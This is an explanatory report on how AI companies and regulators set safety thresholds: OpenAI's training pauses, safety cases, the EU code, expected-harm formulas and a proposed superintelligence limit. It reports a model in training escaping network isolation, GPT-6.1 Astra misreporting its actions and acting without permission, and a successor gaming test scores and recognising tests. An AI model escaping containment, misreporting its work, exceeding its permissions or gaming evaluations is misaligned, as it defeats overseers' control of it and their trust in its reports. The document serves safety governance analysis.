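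OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. These raised the standard, and meeting them caused delay and extra cost. The company had also run smaller experiments to gather more evidence about alignment. It published no pass mark for that evidence, so outsiders can see that it added controls but can't tell how good the results had to be. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself at the time.

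The second pause came after a model in training got past the network isolation on 20 September, 23 days after the restart. This time OpenAI already had a suitable rule, but its systems failed to enforce it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had fixed the flaw. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since described a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

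Engineers can repair a known gap in a network and check the repair directly, which helps explain why the pause was so short. But closing one gap provides little evidence about how many others remain. OpenAI was already confident enough in August to restart its largest run.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed a different standard. OpenAI cancelled its release in late September because the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on these points. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that models for users had to meet an "extremely high bar", but she gave no figure for it.

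Testers saw so many failures that both their best estimate of the risk and the upper bound they could demonstrate were too high, so the problem was the model's behavior rather than the difficulty of proving it safe. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions, which suggests that the problem came from how it had trained this version rather than from the model being too capable to make safe.

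OpenAI has since published a system card for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely gamed its score in Gray Swan's tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI hasn't published a formula for weighing these changes against each other, so we can't be certain whether the evidence improved enough to meet the old standard or the standard changed.

Anthropic delayed initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic made the decision independently of any safety incidents. The delay shows that a company can choose to wait, but not whether the models had failed a particular standard.

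### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, the day news of the cancelled release broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

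The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documentation should cover. Developers would try to break into their own test environments to find weaknesses, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and avoid rewarding models that cheat. They would also measure how often a model recognises a test and set a rate at which training must stop. This last proposal is unusually specific because it makes stopping depend on the quality of the evidence as well as on the model's behaviour.

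Several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Reviewers at one company read the same documents and may want the same project to succeed, so they would probably make some of the same mistakes. The veto is still stricter than the averaging of several estimates that the AI Futures Project suggests for its 1% cap, because one worried reviewer can stop the run.

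By November, OpenAI had at least partly adopted the proposal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

Specialists in older industries have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that many of these cases treat a model as safe because developers found nothing wrong with it just before release. An aircraft engine, by comparison, is safe because engineers reduced its dangers throughout design and construction, and test flights without a crash are only part of its safety case.

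OpenAI's proposal addresses some of this criticism by starting during training. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Feakins and colleagues warn against writing separate safety cases for separate stages. A choice made early in training might cause problems only when the model gets new tools, and two unconnected safety cases could both miss it. The researchers also worry about "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision managers have already made.

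Even a very good safety case needs a target for how small a risk it should establish. Sizewell B's engineers used the failure probability they claimed for the software. OpenAI's managers would have to choose a target themselves.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. To follow it, developers of the most advanced models must estimate the models' risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable and justify the decision. The code requires "state of the art" methods for modelling risk but doesn't define them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus about what they are.

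Each company writes its own acceptance criteria. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers of capability for most types of risk. If OpenAI considers the remaining risk unacceptable, it can't deploy the model without further safeguards. It must also record why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning.

The records could help a regulator notice when a standard changes. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established practice in which an organisation sets its risk criteria before it analyses the risk. A company that chose its criteria after seeing the results could make almost any model pass. A regulator with the earlier criteria on file can at least ask why they changed.

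*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reviews one method that sorts AI risks into bands and records the assumptions behind each estimate, without calculating an exact probability. A regulator could treat the top of a band as an upper bound and compare it with τ. Someone would still have to set τ and show that the true risk was unlikely to lie above the band.

American rules are less settled. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national requirements based on capability, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without additional safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor the attorney general is reported to have said how much risk would be acceptable.

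### Putting thresholds on one scale

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for all companies, measured in expected harm. For each way of misusing AI, they multiply three numbers:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. A further multiplier adjusts for how widely the company releases the model.

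Suppose criminals make 10,000 attacks a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a publicly available model raises the number of attacks to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the total becomes $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. Restricting the model to trusted users might cut the added harm to a fifth, or $40 million. Publishing its weights might double the added harm to $400 million. If the limit on added harm is $100 million, the company could release the model to trusted users but not to the public.

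Many attacks require several steps, and small gains at each step multiply. A five-step attack with a 50% chance of success at each step works about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70%, the attack works about 17% of the time. A threshold based on any single step would miss most of that increase.

The method shows how a common standard could work, but its numbers aren't ready for use. The baseline for worldwide cyber harm is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion. A limit of 1% above the baseline would allow $5 billion in added annual harm using the first figure and $166 million using the second. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they would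 track whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress.

Expected harm, like the British limits on individual risk, does not distinguish between frequent small losses and rare disasters. A regulator would need a separate limit on the probability of catastrophes, and would have to decide whether to compare that limit with a best estimate of the probability or an upper bound on it. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could do this work.

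### A proposed limit on superintelligence

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. If safeguards never improved enough, AI would reach the plateau described in the first section.

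Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand what it did. The first limit would therefore depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Their post does not specify who would enforce the limits.

OpenAI would define the limits partly by perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Scrivens used in his GPT-2 experiment. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could keep a model below the limit and still make it much more capable by letting it reason for longer.

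Using ease of monitoring as the test could matter even more. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests but was harder to monitor, and OpenAI released it. A rule requiring each new model to be at least as easy to monitor as the last would have blocked Astra's release on the same evidence.
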